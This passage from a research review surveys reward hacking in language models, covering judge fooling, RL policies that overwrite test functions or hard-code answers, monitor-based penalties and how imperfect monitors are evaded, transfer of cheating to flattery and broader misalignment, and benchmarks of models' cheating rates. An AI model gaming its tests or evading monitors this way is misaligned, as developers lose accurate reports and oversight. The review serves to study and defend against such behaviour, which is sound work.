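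The team then also trained the same model to act as a critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy now peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Adding the critic worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques.

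*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used much smaller models and grade-school math problems from GSM8K, with two to four seeds for each of 12 combinations of policy and judge. Judges accepted more answers by the end of training in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded acceptance. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. The table shows some results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy on held-out problems.

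| Source of reward | Answers accepted by the judge, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Answer key | No judge | 33% → 32% |

Training on the answer key, the control in the last row, gave this small policy no detectable gain, so its flat accuracy under the strongest judge in the first row is not evidence against that judge. The collapses under the weakest judges are evidence against those judges, since nothing similar happened with the answer key. For a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, training on the answer key raised accuracy by 5.4 points, so that policy's failure to improve under the judges does count against them.

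Judges that were initially better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones were fooled less in the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations. A reward model judging answers about a story it hasn't seen is close to the worst case on this measure. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on how far the policy's ability exceeds the judge's. Wang found some evidence against that explanation, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations.

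These mathematics experiments show only that policies can fool language models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a test with human participants in which an AI assistant gave advice in a simulated marketplace. Paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, harmed people's decisions more after RLHF than before, while vague wording harmed them less. This fits the original claim that RLHF can make a model more misleading to people, but the marketplace task differs too much from QuALITY for the result to settle the dispute about that experiment.

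## Training on code, and whether learned cheating carries over to other tasks

In the programming half of Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reward came from running the code, so the model had no judge to persuade. Developers now train models this way on a large scale, with rewards from program tests or answer keys, and call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Test suites and reward models have different flaws, so curves measured on summaries and chat may not apply to code.

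### How a test suite goes wrong

A reward model that slightly overrates length does so on nearly every response, and a policy can exploit the bias by adding a few words at a time. Program tests may have more specific flaws, such as omitting a case or letting the policy edit them. A response that doesn't exploit the flaw earns no extra reward from it, so training can run for a long time without any cheating, which can then increase quickly once the policy finds the flaw.

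Developers can easily check a program with held-out tests, which they keep out of training. If the program passes the training tests but fails the held-out ones, either it has an ordinary bug or the policy has gamed the training tests.

The check misses cheating that involves copying a correct solution. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that, early in training on software tasks, found the finished solution elsewhere in their working environment and copied it. The same thing happened on two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench. A copied solution is correct code, so it would also pass held-out tests, and the two pass rates would rise together. The developers removed the leftover copies and restored protected test files before scoring.

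### Whether to expect a rise and fall

A simple calculation suggests that best-of-n sampling against pass/fail tests should not produce the rise and fall in quality seen with reward models. Let p be the share of a model's responses that really solve a problem, and c the share that pass by cheating. If the tests accept every real solution, best-of-n picks at random among the responses that pass, and the chance of ending up with a real solution is

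[1 − (1 − p − c)ⁿ] · p/(p + c).

With p = 20% and c = 1%, the real success rate rises from 20% with one sample to 93% with 16, then levels off at 95% without ever falling. On a problem the model can't solve, p is zero, so real success stays at zero while the pass rate climbs toward 100% as samples are added. The ideal policy under a KL penalty behaves similarly, because it multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor.

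Actual reinforcement learning adjusts one network across thousands of problems. If training can't make honest attempts succeed more often, it can still raise the reward by making cheating more frequent. Suppose honest attempts pass 40% of the time and cheating always passes. Going from 1% cheating to 90% raises the pass rate from 41% to 94% and lowers real success from 40% to 4%. Real success can therefore fall on code, but the fall should begin when the policy finds a loophole rather than at a predictable distance from the starting model.

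*Countdown-Code* allows a direct comparison, because the training reward never includes the true reward. Of eight models trained directly with GRPO, only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. All had passed the tests, but o4-mini had cheated unprompted in about 1.2% of them. By the end of reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned this way cheated on 96% of problems. In some models real success levelled off when cheating began, and in others it fell as cheating replaced correct solutions.

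When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning the same Qwen model, cheating stayed near zero throughout and real success reached about 78%. The task, reward and algorithm were identical, so the difference came from fewer than 200 examples. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after fine-tuning on the unfiltered solutions.

The share of bad examples matters more than their number. With the dataset fixed at 2,000 solutions, all three small models tested began cheating earlier when a larger share of the solutions cheated. Llama 3.2 3B had a final cheating rate of about 80% whether that share was 5%, 10% or 20%. Qwen2.5 3B had a final rate of about 19% at the 5% share and roughly 50% at the higher shares.

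If the policy can't find a gap in the verifier, performance should rise steadily, as Shen and colleagues saw on their tasks with a verifier. Performance on code could still fall with other tests.

### Cheating that nobody demonstrated

A December 2025 experiment shows how cheating can start without any examples of it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The prompt included the name of the function that would run the tests, but no mention that the model could replace that function with its own version.

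Before training, the model cheated or tried to on 0.09% of problems. In every run without a countermeasure, cheating became more common than correct solutions within about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end, the model cheated on 79% of test problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem but also tried to replace the tests. The researchers changed the function's name for the final evaluation, so the model had not simply memorized the name. In some runs, the model combined correct solutions with attempts to cheat before it switched to cheating alone.

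The prompt's wording seems to matter. When the prompt also explained that the function raises an error if any test fails, the final rate was only about 21%. The researchers ran this version once, so part of the difference may be chance.

#### Penalties, screening and imperfect monitors

The researchers tried two remedies that use a monitor to flag cheating. One penalizes flagged responses, and the other, screening, leaves them out of the update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept cheating at about 0% and screening allowed 0.9%. Models trained with either remedy also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. Screening probably lets some cheating through because it doesn't discourage related habits, such as adding unnecessary test code to a correct solution.

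Imperfect monitors are more realistic, and the reward scheme shows why they can fail. A correct program earned 3.5 points, of which 0.5 was for formatting. A flagged cheat kept only the 0.5. If the monitor catches 90% of cheats, cheating earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points,

which is more than the 0.5 for an honest but wrong program. When most honest attempts fail, cheating still pays. With a 90% accurate monitor, one of three penalty runs learned to cheat, and the average rate across the three was 15%.

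To prevent cheating, though, a monitor's overall accuracy is probably less important than the share of cheats it catches. A monitor that read the model's internal activations was only 80% accurate during training, yet the penalty runs that used it ended with no cheating. A language-model judge was right only about half the time but caught 85 to 95% of cheats. Penalties based on it also gave some protection, but its many false alarms made the model worse at programming.

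A third remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model to exploit loopholes during training and removes the instruction afterwards. Its results varied widely between runs in this experiment. In *Countdown-Code*, it nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was removed, though real success fell early in training and only partly recovered. Penalties worked well on both tasks. Stern warnings in the prompt also suppressed cheating in *Countdown-Code*, but the strictest version reduced real success to zero. A study that tracked only the cheating rate would have ranked that version among the best remedies.

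*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* pairs a similar coding task for Qwen3-4B with medical conversations that partly reward flattery. The best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole. Such comparisons are rare because most remedies for cheating on code have been tested only on code.

### Adding speed to the reward

Tests can also measure how fast a program runs. This turns a pass/fail reward into a graded one, closer to the scores that reward models give. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained models on competitive programming problems. Their main measure counts a program only if it is correct and ranks within the fastest 50%, or 30%, of human submissions.

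Adding a reward for short running time to the usual correctness reward raised scores at the 50% threshold by only 5% at most on the original tests. Those tests took an average of 0.088 seconds, so small disturbances in timing could hide real differences. Timing on the machines that also ran the training was so unreliable that rerunning identical code moved its rank among human solutions by an average of 41 percentage points.

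Chambon and colleagues therefore wrote larger tests and ran them on isolated machines. With these better measurements, the policy could learn to write faster programs. A simple reward for total running time raised the score at the 50% threshold by 15%, but lowered the share of programs that were correct at any speed by 2 to 4%.

The way a reward combines correctness and speed can explain such a trade. Suppose a careful approach is correct 80% of the time and has a speed score of 0.3, while an aggressive approach is correct 50% of the time and has a speed score of 0.9. If the reward adds correctness and speed, the aggressive approach earns more (0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, compared with 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1). If only correct programs get credit for speed, the careful approach earns more (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, compared with 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95).

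Chambon and colleagues compared several ways of combining correctness and speed in the reward. With ordinary training for correctness, the share of programs that were correct and within the fastest 30% was 7.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13.7% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The best set-ups raised these shares to 19.1% and 30.9% without reducing overall correctness. With one of the speed rewards, switching to problems on which human solutions all took similar times cut the score at the 30% threshold by 43.5%.

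An earlier system, Afterburner, added scores for format, correctness and speed. Chambon and colleagues report that it made programs more efficient overall but raised the share slower than every human solution from 0.33% to 7.33%. A better average speed can therefore hide a growing share of very slow programs.

### Transfer after training on examples

A model that learns to cheat on one task may or may not cheat on others. Many experiments that test this teach cheating by example, because that is quicker than waiting for the model to discover it.

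The best-known dataset of this kind is School of Reward Hacks, by Taylor and co-workers (2025). Each task includes an exploitable scoring rule. One task asks for a thank-you note and scores it by counting phrases such as "grateful". Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that models fine-tuned on such conversations also cheated on unseen tasks, including some that were more realistic and some that involved more serious cheating. Many of the training conversations had nothing to do with computers. Some of the models, but not all, also became misaligned in other ways.

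Another experiment used 8,993 tasks written by a language model. Each prompt explains how the model will earn its reward and makes clear that the available exploit is forbidden. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 tasks in which cheating did only minor harm, half of them with some oversight to evade. They tested it on tasks in which cheating did serious harm and required evading oversight. The rate of successful cheating rose from 28% to 78%. After training only on tasks without oversight, it rose from 23% to 50%.

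The two starting rates are for the same model on the same kind of test, so a difference of a few points can arise by chance, but the increases are much too large to be explained that way. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, however, showed almost no change when trained without oversight. Human checkers found that 22 of 25 exploitable tasks worked as intended.

The increase may still be weak evidence about cheating that arises in ordinary training. Every task had the same layout, and the scoring rule was always in the prompt. Learning to choose whatever commands maximize the stated score would be enough to produce the increase, even if the model had no tendency to search for loopholes that nobody has described.

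Fine-tuning on examples can also show how much of a change in behavior comes from ability and how much from inclination. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. Without being asked, GPT-OSS models used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen models in fewer than 5%, a difference that would largely be missed if the test prompt requested exploits.

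#### From a puzzle to ordinary programming

*Countdown-Code* combines fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning. After training on the number puzzle, the models wrote programs for HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. Another language model checked for solutions written only to satisfy the visible tests. Of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed those tests, it flagged 4% before training and 41% afterwards. For Qwen3-8B, it flagged 3% after fine-tuning on examples and 17% after reinforcement learning.

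The models cheated on the puzzle by tampering with the tests, and on HumanEval by writing answers for particular test cases into the program. *Countdown-Code* concludes that the models learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. The difference in method supports this, but the HumanEval prompts used the same file layout as the puzzle, which may have cued the models to cheat. The models cheated less often on LeetCode problems.

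#### Between code and flattery

Few researchers have tested transfer between code and chat in both directions. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) did so with a policy it calls the Hacker. Training the Hacker to game code raised its rate of flattering answers from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the reward favoured flattery. Training it on flattery raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

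A detector trained on one kind of cheating transferred less well. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a cheating response higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.75 to 0.77 for transfer between flattery and excessive length, but only 0.55 to 0.62 between code and either of those. Cheating can therefore spread from chat to code even when a detector trained on chat barely detects it in code.

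### Transfer after trial and error

Yudelson and Ivanov used a setup closer to ordinary training. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b by reinforcement learning on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes, without telling the models about them. Both models learned many ways to cheat. GPT-OSS's written reasoning often included an explicit plan to cheat, while Kimi's never did.

The trained models cheated much more often than the original ones on new tasks, including School of Reward Hacks and a chess game against a strong program. The increase was large where the task resembled the training or the scoring was fairly obvious, and small elsewhere. In unfamiliar settings, the models tended to try the first exploit they thought of and then stop. When they came across a way to raise their score, they usually used it.

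Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned transferable tricks and a mild inclination to use them, rather than a general drive for reward. They concede that longer or better-tuned training might have produced something stronger, and that almost all of the training tasks were software engineering. The result therefore can't show how far cheating would spread after training on a more varied mix of tasks.

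#### One trained model, three different answers

The test task can determine whether transfer appears at all. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on some of the same environments, then tested it on ImpossibleBench, which alters the tests of existing coding problems to contradict the instructions. An honest solution can't pass these tests, so every pass counts as cheating.

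The same training raised the model's rate of cheating from 3% to 38% on short programming problems, but only slightly on repairs to larger software projects and on School of Reward Hacks. A researcher with only one of these benchmarks would report either strong transfer or almost none, depending on which one they had.

The starting rates explain part of this. The untrained model already cheated often on School of Reward Hacks, so a small increase there doesn't mean the model was resistant. The result on software repairs is harder to explain, because those tasks resemble the multi-step training tasks more than the short problems do.

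Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether good behaviour transfers. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained some models to follow a set of written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. These models still learned to cheat on the coding benchmarks, but even afterwards they cheated about half as often as the original on School of Reward Hacks. Continuing to reward them for following the rules in conversation, which took up about a quarter of each training step, did not reduce cheating on code. A safety check that used only conversational tasks would have made this training look far more effective than it was.

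Three Claude monitors, each set to falsely flag 2% of honest transcripts, also caught a smaller share of the rule-trained models' cheating on the software repairs. The rule-trained models seemed to cheat on repairs where cheating is less obvious.

### From cheating to wider misalignment

The most serious claim about transfer is that learning to cheat on code makes a model misbehave when nothing is being scored. MacDiarmid and co-workers at Anthropic reported this in November 2025. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) set out to reproduce the result, so their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describes the original experiment's design in detail.

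Anthropic's researchers trained models on coding environments from the company's production training. The models first learned about loopholes in these environments either from the prompt or through fine-tuning on synthetic documents, such as invented articles and blog posts, that discussed them. Models that went on to exploit the loopholes later did worse on unrelated tests, including tests of sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. Preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, or using inoculation prompting reduced the problem.

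Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment using four open models and a set of programming problems with three loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings. When only documents described the loopholes, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

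Misalignment was much less consistent. The main score averages six tests, and most of it comes from one that checks whether the model frames a colleague. The table shows the four runs that learned to cheat from documents. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Model and seed | Average of six tests | Frames a colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
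| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

Without that one test, the first run would rank as the least misaligned instead of the most. The two Olmo 7B runs differed only in random seed, but their rates on the test were 26 points apart.

The documents may also contribute. Two of the four models became more misaligned after being trained on them, before any reinforcement learning on code. Anthropic's researchers did not see this effect. At least in the open models, part of the later misalignment could come from text that presents cheating as a recognizable kind of bad behaviour.

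Yudelson and Ivanov used neither documents nor hints, and found practically no wider misalignment on the same six tests. Adding prompts that called cheating evil, which the models learned to ignore, did not produce any either. Both models were capable of it, since they became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning in a separate check. How a model learns to cheat may therefore matter as much as whether it cheats. This is still a hypothesis, because the studies also differ in their coding tasks and training settings.

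### Whether training makes models follow the grader

A model could also learn to do whatever it believes the scoring process rewards, which is broader than cheating but narrower than general misalignment. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeker behaves well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. A model can also cheat out of a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader.

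Observing behaviour is not enough to detect reward-seeking, since an honest model and a reward-seeker act alike when the grader wants what the developer wants. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on synthetic documents saying that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy read documents with the two preferences swapped. If f is one of the styles, the measure is

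(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when users prefer f).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Naming two parties is essential because, in early trials that named only one, models inferred that everyone else shared the stated preference, so the measure couldn't show whom they were trying to please.

Højmark and colleagues tried the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 afterwards for GPT-OSS-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may be less relevant to Kimi, a model from another company.

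#### The o3 training run

They also tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed much less, so they had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

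The average combines tasks with different results. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on an exercise about keeping a promise, but the evidence was mixed on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma and on longer programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues suggest that these last two settings may elicit less reward-seeking, or that models may recall the documents less often in them. If models do recall the documents less often, the weaker result would reflect a flaw in the measurement.

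In the promise exercise, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish the job without it. One copy of the model read that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other read the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
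| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second exercise, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. In the promise exercise, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour. Almost all of the gap comes from the copy that believed honesty would be rewarded.

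This evidence comes from one training run, and each measurement is of a fine-tuned copy of a model. It is still unusually relevant to ordinary training, because nobody designed the o3 run to teach cheating. However, the documents state exactly what the grader rewards, whereas a model in an ordinary task has to work that out.

That difference may reconcile this study with Yudelson and Ivanov's. Their models took the highest-scoring action when they found it, but rarely searched for it. Redwood's models, which came from the same two base models, followed the grader's preference once documents had supplied it. Training on exploitable code could make a model more responsive to a known reward without making it much better at finding an unknown one. In that case, tests that include the scoring rule will show far more transfer than tests where the model must discover it.

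The share of training tasks that can be exploited may also affect whether cheating carries over. Every coding environment in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment had a loophole, whereas a developer's usual mixture contains many tasks on which only honest work earns reward. A policy trained on such a mixture could learn to cheat only where it works, or it could cheat too rarely for the behavior to carry over to other tasks.

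## Cheating rates of released models on different benchmarks

Developers rarely disclose the rewards they used to train a released model. Outside researchers can still give the model tasks that contain a loophole and count how often it cheats. This measures task gaming but doesn't show whether training ever rewarded the cheating.

Four public benchmarks take this approach. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains the programming tasks that Khursheed and colleagues used, which only a cheating program can pass. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives coding agents difficult contest problems and access to the test files. Nearly all of these problems can be solved honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses longer tasks, such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through log files. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched the newest benchmark,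 *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as cheating | Who decides | Models | Range of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | 103 short programming problems and 349 software repairs | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | The tests themselves | 8 | About 2% to 76% on software repairs |
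| EvilGenie | 154 hard contest problems | Hard-coding answers or altering the tests | Automatic checks and language-model judges, then a person | 3 coding agents, and 10 models in a simpler set-up | For the coding agents, 0.7% to 2.1% on clear problems and 22% to 44% on ambiguous ones |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Four families of six-step data and software jobs | Six kinds of shortcut, including altering the grader and inventing intermediate results | Fixed rules applied to activity logs | 13 | 0% to 13.9% |
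| Frontier Hazard Tracker | 25 scenarios in 11 environments | Fooling the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | Gray Swan, which writes and runs the scenarios | 20 | 0.8% to 62.8% |

### What counts as a cheat

ImpossibleBench needs no judge, because a model can't pass the tests without violating its instructions. Its "one-off" tasks change the expected answer in a single test, and its "conflicting" tasks add a test that contradicts an existing one. The prompt tells the model to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. However, a model that tries to cheat and fails counts as honest. Gabor and colleagues found three clear cases in which Claude hard-coded answers, and in at least two of them the program still failed the visible tests.

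On EvilGenie, a person makes the final decision on anything the automatic checks or the judges flag. The next table gives the results for three commercial coding agents as numbers of problems.

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear problems solved honestly, of 145 | 112 | 61 | 85 |
| Clear problems with hard-coded answers or altered tests | 1 | 3 | 1 |
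| Clear problems with a partial solution that fits many tests | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Ambiguous problems with hard-coded answers, of 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Gabor and colleagues don't count partial solutions as reward hacking. For example, a program that solves small inputs but returns a fixed guess for large ones could be an honest best effort. Counting such programs raises Claude's reward hacking rate on the clear problems from 2% to 23%, so the definition affects the rate more here than the choice of agent does.

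The tests for the ambiguous problems reject some correct answers, and a few are almost impossible to pass without cheating. Agents cheated much more often on these problems, but there are only nine of them, too few to rank the agents.

Thaman applies fixed rules to a log of every command and file access. A run can count as cheating even if its answer is correct. A manual check found cheating in 47 of 50 flagged runs and in none of 50 unflagged runs. However, finding none in a sample of 50 is compatible with missed cheating in up to about 6% of unflagged runs, which is higher than most of the models' measured cheating rates.

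Gray Swan's definition of cheating is the broadest. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was using. The agent didn't falsify any test result, so ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie have no equivalent. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data, which also makes it hard for outsiders to re-score the runs under a narrower definition.

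### Whether models keep their rank

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 appear on both ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie.

| Tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench, one-off software repairs | 76% | 48% |
| ImpossibleBench, short problems with a full set of tools | About 0% | About 5% |
| EvilGenie, clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| EvilGenie, ambiguous problems | 44% | 33% |

Each model cheats more than the other on two of the four sets. Only the difference on the first set is much too large to be chance, so the table is better evidence that the ranking isn't stable across sets than that it reverses between any particular two.

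Other pairs of models also change order between benchmarks. GPT-5 cheated slightly more often than o3 on conflicting software repairs (54% vs. 49%) but far less often on conflicting short problems (1% vs. 33%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated the most of the ten models tested on EvilGenie's clear problems, which included o4-mini, but on the Reward Hacking Benchmark it cheated less than half as often as o4-mini (3.9% vs. 8.4%).

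Newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet across three benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench's one-off repairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated 70% of the time, compared with 54% for Opus 4.1 and 48% for Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated 0% of the time on both EvilGenie and the Reward Hacking Benchmark.

#### Developers

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists GPT-6.2 Astra first at 0.8%, followed by three more OpenAI models, then Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%.

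The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite order between the two companies when it tested the hacking ability of older models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 475 runs each. Even if all runs were independent, only the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model with the highest rate, would be clearly larger than expected by chance.

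Models from the same developer can have very different cheating rates. On Gray Swan's test, Google's recent models range from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%.

#### Differences between tasks and between models

On ImpossibleBench, changing the type of task affects the cheating rate about as much as changing the model. GPT-5's rate on conflicting tasks is 53 percentage points higher for software repairs than for short problems. Across models, rates on the conflicting repairs range from about 2% for GPT-4.1 to at least 54%. GPT-4.1 produced only 13 cheating transcripts in two runs through the 349 tasks. The tools available to the models also differed between the short problems and the repairs, so the subject matter may not explain the whole gap between them.

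On the Reward Hacking Benchmark, cheating rates vary much more between models than between tasks. The table shows some of the rates Thaman reports. The hard versions of the tasks take more work to solve honestly but have the same shortcuts.

| Model | Lowest of four families | Highest of four families | Standard tasks overall | Hard tasks overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
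| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o4-mini | 5.2% | 10.1% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 7.5% | 14.5% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 12.1% | 15.8% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The task families share the same tools, system prompt and detection rules, so a model's cheating rates should vary less across them than across separate benchmarks.

The family rates also look too regular for the sample size. All 13 models come in the same order on every family, apart from ties. Thaman ran ten instances of each family per model, or 60 scored steps. At that sample size, a rate of 8% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so models as close as o1 and o3-mini should swap places fairly often. A single cheat in 60 steps would be 1.7%, so some reported rates, which are as low as 0.3%, can't be simple shares of 60 steps. The large gap between the best and worst models is more trustworthy than the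 exact order or the differences between families.

#### The prompt and the set-up

Changing the instructions can matter more than changing the task or the model. On the conflicting short problems, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain any flawed test instead of writing code to pass it. Under the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time, although both models had cheated more than 85% of the time under the loosest prompt.

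Giving models a way to give up has a similar effect. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help on repair tasks with conflicting requirements, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate, initially 50%, changed much less, so the option turned a small difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 into a large one.

Claude models mostly cheated on the conflicting repairs by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. Making the tests read-only therefore reduced cheating most in models such as Opus 4.1.

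Benchmarks also usually test one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat by a teammate. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model's cheating rate when working alone may be a poor predictor of how it behaves in a team.

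### Single tasks and chains of tasks

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, where each step needs the previous step's output. The grader recomputes earlier results, so a made-up file with the right format doesn't pass. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately as chains grew to four steps, jumped at five and then levelled off.

A longer chain gives a model more chances to cheat, so some increase is expected even if its behaviour never changes. If a model cheats on 1.5% of steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one cheat is 1.5% for one step, 7% for five and 10% for seven. However, this would produce a steady climb rather than a jump followed by a plateau.

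Thaman attributes the jump to a hidden check, which first appears at the fifth step in every family. Before that step, the agent can verify its own work. If this is right, the jump comes from the type of check rather than the length of the job. Comparing the fifth step on its own with the same step at the end of a chain would help separate the two effects.

The evidence for the jump is weak. Each model attempted five chains of each length, so the 13 models attempted 65 chains at each length. The average rate at length five was 8.1%, or about five cheating chains. If we treat the chains as independent, the uncertainty range is about 2.5% to 17%.

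### When better models have less reason to cheat

Gabor and colleagues found that newer Anthropic reasoning models cheated less on EvilGenie, but warn that the cheating may simply have moved to harder tasks. If a model solves a share s of the tasks honestly and cheats on a share c of the rest, the measured rate is

(1 − s) · c.

With c = 20%, raising the solve rate from 50% to 90% cuts the measured cheating rate from 10% to 2%. The model still cheats on 20% of the tasks where it gets stuck, but it gets stuck less often.

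The EvilGenie counts allow a rough correction for the number of problems each model failed to solve honestly. On the clear problems, Claude hard-coded answers to three and Codex to one, but Claude also left more problems without an honest solution (84, compared with 33 for Codex). As a share of those problems, the hard-coding rates were similar, at 3.6% for Claude and 3.0% for Codex, although there were too few cases for a reliable comparison, even before the correction. Claude still wrote partial solutions for far more of the problems it hadn't solved honestly (36%, compared with 3% for Codex).

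Results on the hard tasks in the Reward Hacking Benchmark support the warning more directly. A typical honest solution to these tasks takes roughly twice as much work, 23 tool calls instead of 12, but the available shortcuts are the same. All 13 models cheated more on the hard tasks. The increases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which both started at 0%, are too small to be significant individually, but the pattern across all 13 models is clear.

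Ability can't explain every difference in cheating rates. On the standard tasks, o3 completed 87.9% of its runs correctly and GPT-4o completed 79.5%, yet o3 cheated about 13 times as often. If models cheated only because they got stuck, GPT-4o should have cheated more.

ImpossibleBench removes the problem by giving every model a solve rate of zero, but it introduces the opposite problem, because a cheat counts only if the program also passes all the other tests. Suppose two models both try to cheat on 60% of tasks. If the first passes the remaining tests in 80% of those attempts and the second in 50%, their measured cheating rates will be 48% and 30%.

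This may be why Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier repairs, and generally higher rates for more capable models. Their result doesn't contradict Thaman's, because making a task harder gives a model more reason to cheat when an honest solution exists, but mainly makes the cheat harder to complete when none does. A more capable model therefore tends to look better than a weaker one on a benchmark like EvilGenie and worse on one like ImpossibleBench, even if both are equally willing to cheat.

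Gray Swan's ranking would be more useful if it also gave the share of runs in which each model completed the task honestly. A cheating rate of 0.8% on tasks that are easy for a model would be much weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same rate on tasks it often fails.

### When the detector makes mistakes

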